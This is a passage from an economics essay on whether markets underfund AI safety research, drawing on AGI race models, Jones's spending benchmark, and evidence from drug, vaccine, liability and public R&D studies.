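A company can also make its rivals more careful by convincingly committing to a slower and safer approach. The rivals then have less reason to hurry, and all the companies may end up better off. For the same reason, a company might want regulation that binds the whole industry. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that calls for such regulation need not be "acts of public-minded restraint", because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

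A government could create such a competitor by paying for an AGI project that puts safety ahead of speed. The project might reach AGI first with a safer system, and its caution would encourage private companies to slow down. The benefit depends on the project staying cautious and on its rivals believing that it will. That may be difficult, because governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, and may not want to slow down while other countries continue. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments.

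Funding safety research outside the companies may not stop them from racing either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate outside their control. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies can sometimes cooperate by pausing while the gap is small. But the model also has an equilibrium in which both always race, and neither gains by slowing down alone. In one version, this equilibrium can survive even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as AI's maximum speed. A public programme could therefore produce a lot of good research without getting companies to wait for it. Pausing becomes easier to sustain if the companies take any of society's losses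 into account.

The claim that more competitors make a race more dangerous is less secure than the claim that a race discourages safety. Polborn (2025) opens with the dilemma facing the American and German nuclear weapons projects in 1942. In his model, the danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Models of similar races can thus produce opposite results when a competitor is added. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and tries to measure its parts. It divides the incentive to race into impatience, disregard for harm to others, and the desire to win.

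### How much society should spend

A race model can show that companies spend less on safety than they would if they acted together, but not what the right amount is. Jones starts with a typical person who divides income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk from AI. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either causes extinction or never threatens it again. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

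u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

u(c) is the benefit from consumption now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as spending rises, and βV is the discounted value of the person's remaining life. At the best level of spending, another dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would if the person consumed it:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives:

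x/c = [−δ′(x) × x/δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV/(u′(c) × c)]

If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, then x/c is s/(1 − s), and the equation becomes:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones assumes the risk is 1% and thinks effectiveness is at least 0.01, so 1% more spending would reduce the risk to 0.9999% or less. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and this ratio gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

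His full model gives a much higher figure of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. With American GDP at about $85,000 per person, that is more than $13,000 per person each year. He assumes that unlimited spending could remove half of the 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The figure is higher because effectiveness is 0.275 at the best level of spending instead of 0.01. The other two factors are lower than in the simple calculation. The remaining risk is 0.67%, and the value of life is about 102 times annual consumption, partly because people will have fewer years left when the danger arrives. The product of the three factors is 18.8%, which corresponds to 15.8% of GDP.

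Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
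| Future people equal in number to the present population also count | 29.5% |

More effective safety spending can raise or lower the share of GDP that society should spend on it. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, society needs less money to remove most of that risk than it would if spending were less effective.

The best amount to spend is zero if even the first dollar does too little good. In Jones's approximation, this happens when the product of three numbers is less than 1: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years of spending, and the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk as a share of annual GDP. The baseline values are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, so their product is 3. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. It would also be zero if the total risk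 were 0.1% instead of 1%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random, including risks anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, at least 1% in 65.1%, and between zero and 1% in the remaining 1.8%. These percentages depend on the input ranges Jones chose, so they aren't the odds that a given level of spending is right.

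The weak point of Jones's benchmark is the effectiveness of safety spending, which nobody has measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of safety measures that several leading developers have adopted voluntarily. Jones also assumes that the first dollars do the most good. If safety research needs large teams and expensive computing before it produces anything useful, small budgets would achieve less than his formula implies.

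The size of the risk is also uncertain. Jones cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These are opinions about an event that has never happened, but they suggest that 1% isn't an extreme assumption. Still, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could accept the model and conclude that society should spend nothing on reducing it.

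Another objection is that Jones treats the danger as a single event. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* that reducing existential risk is worth less when the risk is high. Humanity gains less from surviving one danger if it then faces another. This objection is serious for calculations that count many future generations. It matters less for Jones's baseline, which counts only people now alive, because another 1% risk in the following decade would hardly shorten their expected lives.

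Jones supports his result by comparing it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. This shows that people will accept large losses to avoid death. But Americans reduced that risk by limiting economic activity, which differs from paying for research with uncertain results. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was relatively short and that 4% may not have been the right amount.

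### The harms behind the disagreement

The models differ on the effect of competition mainly because they cover different harms. When a travel agency's chatbot gives bad advice, the agency pays for the mistake and may lose customers to rivals, so competition gives it a reason to be careful. In a race to AGI, a catastrophe hurts the careful company as much as the careless one, and the careful company is less likely to win. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* likewise predicts that strong competition will produce considerable safety investment for many types of accident, but not for catastrophes.

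The two models also differ in what a company gives up for safety. In Tsoy's model, firms spend money on it, and the extra training doesn't make their products less useful or delay their release. In the race model, companies lose time. If safety work on a catastrophic risk caused no delay, there would be less reason to expect companies to neglect it, although each would still consider only its own share of the damage. Conversely, a company that ran lengthy tests for ordinary faults could lose customers if its rivals released their products first.

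Jones's benchmark covers extinction but not ordinary accidents, so it can't show whether companies spend too little on making chatbots reliable. It also doesn't predict what a company would spend, because a purely self-interested developer would count only its profits and the lives of its own people, a tiny part of the total that Jones counts. Jones thinks the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient, and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

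These models largely omit harms that spread across many people, appear late or are hard to trace to their source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies have less incentive to prevent such harms. The political polarization in Korinek and Balwit's example is one of them. The profit motive may be weakest here, because a developer would bear some of the damage from a catastrophe but can escape these harms entirely.

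## Natural experiments on what private research responds to

Economists have measured how strongly research follows profit in industries other than AI, mostly in medicine. This is hard to measure because profit and research affect each other. A good new drug creates its own sales, so when a large market has a lot of research, we can't tell which came first. Natural experiments avoid this problem by using changes in profit that researchers did not cause, such as those from a new law or a change in the population.

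Suppose a law raises the price that insurers pay for drugs against disease A but not disease B. Companies then increase their trials for A from 10 a year to 18, and for B from 10 to 13. Better laboratory methods or some other common cause probably added 3 trials to each, so economists credit the law with 5 extra trials instead of 8. This assumes that the two fields would otherwise have grown equally and that the law didn't draw researchers from B to A. If 2 of the trials for A would otherwise have been for B, then B would have had 15 trials without the law, and so would A, given equal growth. The law then added 3 trials for A but removed 2 for B, for a total gain of 1.

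### An ageing population

Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used changes in the age of the American population to measure changes in the potential market for drugs. Between 1970 and 2000, the baby boomers moved from youth into middle age, so the market for drugs that young people take shrank relative to that for drugs that middle-aged people take. Acemoglu and Linn sorted drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from the late 1990s to estimate the share of income each age group spent on each category. They held these shares fixed and let only the groups' total incomes change, so a successful new drug couldn't inflate the measure by attracting more buyers.

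When a category's potential market grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs approved in it rose by about 4%. The estimate was similar for the 442 drugs whose active ingredient was new to the American market. Medical need, measured by the years of life lost before age 65 to the diseases in each category, had no significant effect on approvals, and including it hardly changed the effect of market size.

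Approvals of drugs with new active ingredients responded most strongly to the size of the market five years later. Because research begins 10 to 15 years before approval, Acemoglu and Linn infer that companies respond to changes in demand they expect 10 to 20 years ahead. A long wait therefore does not necessarily discourage a company that is confident of being paid.

The study's main weakness is that populations age smoothly, so the effect of ageing is hard to separate from other gradual changes. When Acemoglu and Linn allowed each of 16 broad drug classes to follow its own trend, their main estimates became too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero. The same happened when they left out antibiotics. They also found no link between the size of the American market and pharmaceutical patents, although one appeared when they added the populations of Western Europe and Japan.

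### A much smaller estimate

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, estimated that 1% more expected revenue produces only 0.23% more new drugs. They used sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007. Because new drugs can themselves change revenue, they used only the part of revenue that they could predict from population, national income and deaths from each type of disease. They had only eleven years of sales, so they estimated the rest of each drug's lifetime revenue from the average pattern in its class. The 0.23% is an average across disease classes that respond differently. When they assumed that all classes respond alike, their preferred estimate was 0.10%.

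Much of the gap between 4 and 0.23 comes from the studies' different definitions of market size. Acemoglu and Linn found that the number of new drugs rose by 4% in response to a 1% increase in the potential market. In a separate survey of doctors, they found that actual drug use also rose by about 4% for each 1% increase in the potential market. If new drugs and actual use both rose by 4%, the response to the actual market was roughly one for one. This conversion is imperfect because the new drugs may have caused some of the extra use.

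The estimated responses still differ, at about 1 in one study and 0.23 in the other. Dubois and colleagues suggest that American data may reflect unusually high profit margins. They also argue that the response would be well below 1 if new drugs are getting harder to find and approve. In their model, companies enter a market until its revenue only just covers the cost of developing the drugs. If every drug cost the same to develop, doubling the revenue would double the number of drugs. With a response of 0.23, doubling the revenue adds only about 17% more drugs, so revenue per drug rises by about 70%. Some of that money may pay for better drugs, which a count of drugs misses. The rest could go to duplicated research, harder scientific problems and more expensive trials.

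Their estimate implies that one more new drug requires about $2.5 billion in extra lifetime revenue. They consider this plausible because developing a drug costs $0.8 billion to $1 billion, and production, distribution and marketing use up about half the revenue. A company would therefore need $1.6 billion to $2 billion in revenue to break even.

Moving research from one area to another is also different from increasing the total. Acemoglu and Linn compare drug categories within the same period, and warn that their estimate describes how companies divide up their research, not how much they do in total. Without period controls, the estimated response for non-generic drugs drops from 3.8 to 0.22, although they think other changes over time explain part of the drop. They cite work by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins that shows a similar change of direction in air conditioners. Between 1960 and 1980,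 the typical model sold at Sears became much cheaper but not much more efficient. In the 1980s, it became much more efficient while its cost changed little, which Newell and colleagues attribute to higher energy prices.

### Policies that create demand for vaccines

A government can also raise the private return to research, deliberately or by accident. Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) examines three American policies meant to increase the use of existing vaccines. A 1986 policy protected the makers of certain childhood vaccines from lawsuits by setting up a public fund to compensate people injured by them. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover the full cost of flu vaccination.

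Finkelstein compared vaccine trials for the six diseases affected by these policies with trials for 26 other diseases between 1983 and 1999. The affected diseases had averaged 0.5 new clinical trials a year each in the first four years of the data, and the policies added about 1.2 a year for each disease. After a policy had been in place for seven years, approvals of new vaccines also rose, by 0.3 to 0.4 a year per disease. She found no increase in trials for the affected diseases before the policies began, which makes it less likely that companies had lobbied for the policies because they already had new vaccines on the way.

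The response was small in dollar terms. The hepatitis B and flu policies were expected to raise annual revenue by $518 million and $98 million, an average of $308 million. The extra 1.2 trials a year, at an expected cost of $16.2 million each, added about $19 million in research spending, or roughly 6 cents for each extra dollar of expected annual revenue.

Finkelstein found no effect on animal trials or patents, which come earlier in the development of a vaccine. The 2003 working-paper version of her study, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, interprets the response as the commercialization of existing technology. But her data on animal trials are poorer than her data on human trials, and her estimate for animal trials is imprecise, so the policies might have added as many as 0.45 animal trials a year per disease, close to the average for all the diseases in her sample. Dubois and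 colleagues describe a later study of Medicare's drug coverage, in which Blume-Kohout and Sood found that a 1% larger market led to 2.8% more early-stage clinical trials. These are trials in people, so they don't show whether demand also encourages the basic research that precedes them.

More trials did not always benefit society. Finkelstein concludes that for most of the affected diseases, the extra research only helped companies take sales from each other, although the waste was small. But for one disease, the benefit from new vaccines was larger than the benefit from giving more people the old one. The policies raised the private return in both cases, but the diseases differed in how much room there was for a better vaccine or for more people to be vaccinated.

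### Treatments that take a long time to prove

Some research earns little because its benefits take too long to demonstrate. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied this problem in cancer trials in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* To show that a drug extends life, a company has to wait until enough patients in the trial have died. That happens quickly in advanced cancer, more slowly in early cancer, and slowest in people who don't have cancer yet. The study contrasts two prostate cancer trials. A company paid for a 3-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had not spread.

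Patents favour short trials because a patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before clinical trials begin. A company would have about 17 years to sell a drug under patent after a 3-year trial, but only 2 after an 18-year trial. Acemoglu and Linn note that since 1984, American companies have been able to apply for up to five extra years, with a maximum of 14 years of protection after approval. The longest extension would raise the 2 years to 7.

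Companies also value early profits more than late ones. Suppose each drug would earn $100 million a year while under patent and the company discounts future profits by 10% a year. At the start of the trial, the 17 years of sales are worth about $603 million and the 7 years are worth about $88 million. If each trial costs $200 million, the company runs the short one and turns down the long one, even if both drugs would save the same number of lives. Giving the drug with the long trial 17 years of protection would raise its value only to about $144 million, still less than the cost of the trial, because most of the lost value comes from the wait.

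Budish and colleagues found fewer trials for cancers whose patients live longer, and the drop was steeper among privately financed trials than among publicly financed ones. This could also be because early cancer is a harder scientific problem or needs larger trials, so blood cancers offer a better test. Regulators have long accepted blood and bone marrow measurements in place of survival for these cancers, so companies can get results quickly even when patients live for many years. Private research on blood cancers was much less concentrated on patients with little time to live.

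The study uses this difference to estimate that American patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of research that companies did not do. The estimate assumes that research on other cancers would respond to faster trials as research on blood cancers did, and that it would be similarly productive.

Safety research on distant harms partly fits this pattern. No one can fully prove that a method for controlling AI systems much more capable than today's works until such systems exist. If the harm is a rare catastrophe, people may never be able to tell whether the method prevented it. A company that discounts the future heavily will therefore prefer safety work that reduces complaints this year. The argument about patents matters less for safety methods that developers publish freely. AI development also moves much faster than cancer trials, and a developer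 who expects dangerous systems within two or three years doesn't have to wait 18 years for an answer.

The remedy that worked for blood cancers was an early measurement that regulators accepted in place of the final outcome. Tests for deception or dangerous abilities could serve the same purpose for AI, letting a company show customers or regulators that a safety method works before anything goes wrong. But doctors can check whether a blood measurement predicts survival because they eventually learn which patients lived, while there is no record of catastrophes to check an AI test against. If a test predicts danger poorly, paying companies for good scores would direct research towards raising scores instead of reducing the danger.

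### Making firms pay for harm

Liability law raises the private return to safety research by making a company pay when its product injures someone. It also makes selling the product more expensive, so a company may leave the market. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. Low to moderate costs were associated with more research and more new products, while very high costs were associated with less of both. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The study is not a natural experiment, though, because companies with dangerous products may differ from others in ways that also affect their research.

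Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have studied medical devices using events that come closer to a natural experiment. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), they examined American state laws that limited how much doctors and hospitals had to pay injured patients. Patenting of medical devices fell after these laws passed, especially in the fields where patients were most likely to sue. A plausible reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits will pay more for safer devices. Holding a company's customers liable can therefore encourage the company to do safety research.

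Their later study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found the opposite effect. Around 1990, after a jaw implant manufacturer went bankrupt, patients whose implants had failed sued DuPont, which had supplied only the raw material. Large suppliers of such materials then stopped selling them for permanent implants. Patenting of new implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices, while the suppliers' own research on materials showed no significant change. The suppliers earned very little from implants and did not design them, so withdrawing was cheaper than trying to make implants safer.

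Finkelstein's study of the vaccine fund also suggests that reducing liability can increase research. Companies started two trials of whooping cough vaccines between 1983 and 1986, before the fund could have affected them, and 14 between 1988 and 1990. But trials of vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella, which the fund also covered, hardly changed.

These results are consistent if liability encourages safety research only when the company that pays can reduce the harm and earns enough from the product to stay in business. The provider in Tsoy's model can recover its liability costs through its fees, but the implant suppliers left the market. Small developers, or groups that release models for free, would be in a similar position to those suppliers if courts held them responsible for everything built on their work. A large AI company is much less likely to give up its main business over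 ordinary claims.

Safety research can also increase without any change in the law. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), Galasso and Luo studied what happened after widespread reports in late 2009 that CT scanners had accidentally given patients too much radiation. Manufacturers then developed more technology to reduce radiation doses than would be expected from trends in comparable devices. Buyers had learned of a danger and wanted protection from it. This is some evidence that a visible AI accident would attract money to safety research, but only for harms that customers notice and can trace to the product.

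### What carries over to AI

In all these studies, private research moved towards work that had become more profitable. AI developers would probably respond in the same direction, but the size of their response may differ. Acemoglu and Linn caution that the drug industry may be unusual because it is so oriented towards research. Even within medicine, estimates of the response vary several-fold.

The evidence applies best to research that makes an AI product more reliable for its buyers. If hospitals or banks will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, its developer has much the same reason to do the research as a drug company with a growing market. The evidence applies less well to safety methods that anyone can copy, because drug companies can usually patent what they discover. There may be no demand for research that prevents harm to outsiders unless a government or court creates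 it.

Finkelstein's results also raise the possibility that demand mainly funds the last stages of research, though her evidence on early research is too imprecise to confirm it. If that pattern holds for AI, customer demand for safety would lead to more testing and more repairs based on known methods, while research on new approaches to alignment would depend more on other funders.

None of these studies covered a field in which the private return disappeared, so they can't show that research stops without it. At a response of 0.23, halving the expected revenue would reduce the number of new drugs by about 15%, and at a response of 1 it would reduce the number by half. We can't infer from either figure what happens in a field that never had paying customers. According to the working-paper version of Finkelstein's study, the policies account for about 70% of the later investment in vaccines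 for the affected diseases, so companies would have made the other 30% anyway. Companies also started about one malaria vaccine trial a year in the late 1990s, although most people at risk of malaria could pay very little. Finkelstein's data show that for-profit companies ran almost all the vaccine trials, but not whether public or charitable money helped to pay for them.

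## Statistical studies of publicly funded research

In 2008 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, paid for 28% of American medical research. Drug companies paid for 37% and foundations for 4%. Agencies and companies both favour promising fields, so the effect of public funding is hard to isolate. The more convincing studies therefore use natural experiments, in which public money reached a field for reasons unrelated to its promise.

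### From medical grants to company patents

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses differences in funding that result from the NIH's rules for ranking applications. A committee of scientists scores and ranks all the applications in its field. Each NIH institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then combines the rankings from many committees and funds applications in order until its budget runs out. Two applications near the cut-off with the same score can therefore have different outcomes because they ranked differently within their own committees.

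Azoulay and colleagues compared fields that received larger and smaller windfalls from grant applications near the funding cut-off, after allowing for the applications' scores. Suppose research on cell signalling in cancer has six applications among the 50 closest to the cut-off, and three should win by chance. If five win, and each grant is worth the average of about $1.6 million, the field gets a windfall of $3.2 million. A windfall in one year did not predict a field's funding in the years before or after, which suggests that windfalls were mostly luck.

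They then linked 153,076 grants awarded between 1980 and 2005 to the papers that acknowledged them, and those papers to the patents that cited them. They also counted company patents that cited similar papers, whoever had paid for the research. This wider count tests for crowding out, because if grants merely replaced work that companies would have done, the total number of company patents in the field would not rise.

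By this wider count, an extra $10 million of NIH money led to 2.7 more company patents in the field, or about one for every two or three grants. The estimate is imprecise, with a usual margin of error from about zero to a little over five patents. Simpler comparisons that don't use the windfalls give more precise estimates of 3.2 to 3.6 patents, but they do less to rule out the possibility that NIH money went to fields that already looked promising. Together, the estimates make complete crowding out unlikely, but they can't rule out partial crowding out, because companies could spend less and still patent more. Azoulay and colleagues suggest this might happen because scientists trained with NIH money later work for companies, or because published results help companies choose better projects.

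Most of the effect comes from companies reading published papers and building on them, and only a small part comes from university scientists' patents. Related work by three of the same researchers found that basic and applied grants led to patents about equally often. So research that its funder gives away can still be useful to companies, as Nelson and Arrow would have expected. But the study counts only results that a company thought were worth patenting, so it doesn't show that companies take up free research when they have no product to sell.

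Research grants are slow to lead to patents. Only 20% of the grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had produced a paper cited by a patent within ten years, although the figure for grants from the early 1990s was on course to reach almost 40%. After 15 years, the figure was over 60% for grants from the institute for allergies and infectious diseases but 20% for grants from the institute for mental health. Azoulay and colleagues warn against treating this as a difference in value for money, because some fields are harder than others and some produce fewer patentable results. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5% of grants had contributed to a patent on an approved drug.

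### Research budgets and national productivity

A successful medical agency may not be typical of public funding, and Clancy raises this concern about any study of a single programme in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. A broader approach is to credit all economic growth to research and divide the gain by the country's research spending. According to Bryan and Williams, Jones and Summers used this method to calculate a social return of up to 67% on American research, which remained at least 20% after they adjusted for other causes of growth and for delays. Clancy points out that this kind of calculation does not separate government research from other research.

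Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, isolated the government's part by studying the research budgets of five American agencies that together account for about 90% of federal research spending. They identified 257 large changes in these budgets between 1947 and 2019, and read presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each one. They excluded 46 that responded to a recession, an energy shock or some other short-term economic problem. Most of the rest served a long-term goal, such as putting a man on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer, which makes the study unusually relevant to mission-driven funding.

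The researchers then tracked the economy for 15 years after each change. They mainly measured total factor productivity, the output businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. When a change in civilian budgets raised the government's accumulated stock of research by 1%, productivity did not move significantly for several years. It then rose slowly and was about 0.2% higher after 15 years.

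Part of this delay occurs before the research begins. Spending hardly changed for the first 18 months after Congress approved the money, and peaked after about six years. The number of new doctorates in science and engineering began to rise significantly after seven or eight years, roughly the time it takes to plan a programme and train a student. An index that weights patents by their value to investors was higher between seven and 13 years after the budget change. The gain in productivity became clear only between eight and 15 years after it.

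Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate that civilian government research has earned a return of 140% to 210% and accounts for at least a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War. A rough calculation shows how the return can be so large. Government research capital has averaged 6.6% of GDP, so adding 1% to it costs about 0.066% of GDP. Part of the 0.2% gain in productivity that followed such an increase came from roads, schools and other public works that expanded at the same time. Excluding their effect, the study's central estimate of the gain is about 0.11%. Dividing 0.11 by 0.066 gives a yearly return of about 170%.

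The size of the return is much less certain than the direction of the effect. An earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* put the return at 150% to 300%. The estimate depends on how much of the gain the researchers attribute to public works, a figure they took from other studies. Estimating effects 15 years ahead is also difficult because 74 years of data contain few separate 15-year periods. Leaving out the moon programme, which supplied some of the largest budget changes, gave about the same gain in productivity but with much more uncertainty.

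Fieldhouse and Mertens found no such lasting effect from military research, although productivity was higher for a few years after defence budgets rose. They suggest that secrecy limits what civilian companies can learn. Defence increases went mainly to product development, which received up to 66 cents of each extra dollar, while civilian increases put more into basic research. The benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear. If secrecy is the reason, a government that paid for AI safety research and classified the results would lose much of the advantage of public funding.

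### Whether public money replaces private money

A grant can crowd out private research by paying for a project that a company would have funded anyway, or by making researchers more expensive for everyone to hire.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, looked for crowding out in industries across the mostly rich countries of the OECD and in individual French firms. They used defence budgets because governments usually set them for military and political reasons. For example, if aerospace normally receives 40% of a country's defence research money and the defence research budget grows by 100, the predicted increase for aerospace is 40, whatever the industry's commercial prospects. The study used these predictions instead of the amounts industries actually received.

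They found that public research funding increased private research funding. In the working-paper version, a 10% increase in government-funded research led firms to fund 4.3% more research themselves. In an industry where firms spend 100 and the government spends 20, this means that if the government spent 2 more, firms would spend 4.3 more. Each additional unit of public money adds less private money where the government already funds a larger share of the research.

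In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion from American wage data. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of trained scientists can't grow quickly, so when the government spends more, part of the money goes into higher pay for the same people. Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high.

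Suppose the government and private companies each spend 100 on researchers who earn 1 each, so there are 200 researchers. The government raises its budget to 130, and pay rises by 10%. The government can now employ 118 researchers, but companies, whose budget is still 100, can employ only 91. Government spending has risen by 30%, but the country has only 4.5% more researchers. Even companies that never applied for a grant have lost researchers, which is why Goolsbee says that government funding directly crowds out private invention.

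The wage effect would also lead studies that measure spending to overstate private research, because companies would be paying more for the same work. Moretti and colleagues therefore checked employment and concluded that firms had hired more research staff, not merely paid higher salaries. This answers the strongest version of Goolsbee's objection for the countries and firms they studied, but it doesn't show that wages stayed the same.

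Fieldhouse and Mertens offer a way to reconcile the results. After an increase in American defence research, the stock of private research rose by as much as 85 cents per public dollar at around five years, but later fell as much as 88 cents below its original path. The increase in private research that Moretti and colleagues found may therefore be temporary in some cases. After an increase in civilian research, private research rose by at most 20 cents per dollar, a small effect but still the opposite of crowding out.

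The number of available researchers probably matters more in AI safety than in most fields, because the field is small and companies compete for the same people. A government that doubled its safety budget in one year might hire from company safety teams and raise everyone's pay. The rise in doctorates that Fieldhouse and Mertens observed suggests the shortage eases as new people finish their training. Until then, the cost of moving scientists to new topics limits how much research a larger budget can buy.

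### Open calls and specified topics

The way a government gives money may matter as much as the amount. Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong (2021) studied a US Air Force programme for small companies. Acemoglu cites their work against top-down research contracts. The Air Force had traditionally issued calls for specific technologies. It then added open calls, in which companies could propose anything they thought it might use, and ran both kinds at the same time.

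The researchers compared companies whose applications had narrowly won with those that had narrowly lost. Since these companies were similar, any later difference between them probably came from the award. Winning an open award made a company more likely to attract venture capital, win military contracts outside the programme and obtain patents. An award on a specified topic had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes, but it made the company more likely to win further awards of the same type. A programme that specifies its topics too closely may therefore end up repeatedly funding the same companies.

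Open calls also attracted newer companies with less experience of defence work. Some of the calls' advantage may therefore come from who applied rather than from the freedom they gave applicants. A funder might still welcome the different applicants, since it can only fund those who apply.

The measures of success are a bigger problem for safety research. Venture capital goes to companies that investors expect to make money. An Air Force contract for a very specific part could have been good value even if the part had no other buyer, but it would count as having no effect in the study. AI safety research that no customer wants could also be valuable without showing any effect on these measures. If a government issued an open call for useful AI safety work, companies would have reason to propose projects that also improve their products. A funder that wants the unprofitable research may have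 to specify the problem and leave the method open.

### The race for the human genome

In most studies the public and private researchers work on different problems, so differences in their results may come from the problems rather than the funding. Human genome sequencing is a rare case where a public project and a company had the same goal. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with money from the US government and later from others, including the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. It was due to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and an instrument maker announced a new company, soon named Celera, and said it would finish in 2001 at a fraction of the cost.

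The public project had been mapping the genome first and then sequencing it piece by piece. Celera broke the whole genome into fragments, sequenced them and used computers to reassemble them. Within days of Celera's announcement, the Wellcome Trust increased its funding. Later that year the public project moved its completion date forward to 2003 and planned a rough draft for 2001. In March 1999 it moved the draft forward to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000 and published them in February 2001. The public project declared its sequence complete in April 2003, two years ahead of the original plan.

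People still dispute how much Celera and the public project sped each other up. The public project changed its timetable so soon after Celera's announcement that competition almost certainly played a part. But faster sequencing machines became available at about that time, and the project's leaders had already been discussing a larger effort. Celera also benefited from the public project, which put its data online within a day. In 2002 three leaders of the public effort, Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, argued that Celera's published sequence had depended heavily on these data. Celera's scientists replied that their own method had worked. If the three leaders were right, Celera's speed doesn't show how quickly a private effort would have finished alone.

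The public project let anyone use its sequences, while Celera charged for access to its data and required companies to negotiate a licence before selling anything based on it. Celera's restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene too, and it had done so for all of them by 2003.

Heidi Williams, in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), used this difference to measure the effect of the restrictions. She compared roughly 1,700 genes that for a time were available only from Celera with genes that the public project had already released. She also tracked research on Celera's genes after they became free. The restrictions reduced later research and product development, such as diagnostic tests, by about 20% to 30%. The gap did not close quickly after the restrictions ended, even though they had lasted two years at most. Scientists had already built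 up knowledge about the genes that were free earlier, which gave others a reason to keep working on those genes.

This supports Arrow's point that a company captures the value of a discovery by restricting its use, but it doesn't show that all ownership has this effect. In later work on gene patents, Sampat and Williams compared successful and unsuccessful applications and found no comparable reduction in follow-up research. Patents require publication, unlike Celera's contracts. Williams's 2013 estimate also leaves out any effect Celera had on how soon the genes were sequenced. If Celera's entry brought the whole genome forward by a year or two, that gain could outweigh a temporary loss on some of the genes, but no one has measured the two together.

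The race suggests that a public project can finish a large technical task without expecting a profit, and that competition from a company can speed it up. However, the target was unusually clear, since both sides knew what a finished genome would look like, and the company expected to sell it. Much of alignment research has neither a clear target nor a result that a company could expect to sell.

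### Innovation without a market

In work published from 2010 onward, the economist János Kornai listed about a hundred major innovations since 1917, most of them products that people use at home or at work. Only one, synthetic rubber, came from a socialist country. The rest came from capitalist countries, and socialist countries that adopted them usually did so years later.

Kornai blamed the planned economy more than its scientists. An inventor whose superiors rejected an idea could not take it to another company or investor, and stood to gain little if it succeeded. His example was Marcell Jánosi, a Hungarian engineer who designed an early small floppy disk in the 1970s. Nobody in Hungary had both the authority and the incentive to make it a product. The managers of state industry showed little interest in mass-producing it and let the patent lapse.

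The count somewhat exaggerates the difference, because socialist countries were poorer than the leading capitalist ones and a list of consumer products favours economies where firms compete for consumers. But these factors can't plausibly explain a result as lopsided as one in about a hundred.

A stronger reply is that central planning differs greatly from research grants in a market economy. Planning removed private companies, competing investors and independent buyers together, so we can't tell from Kornai's count which of these losses mattered. The American system of public research funding keeps all three. Fieldhouse and Mertens note that businesses, universities and jointly run research centres do most US government-funded research. A scientist whom one agency rejects can apply to another or to a foundation, and any company can use the published results.

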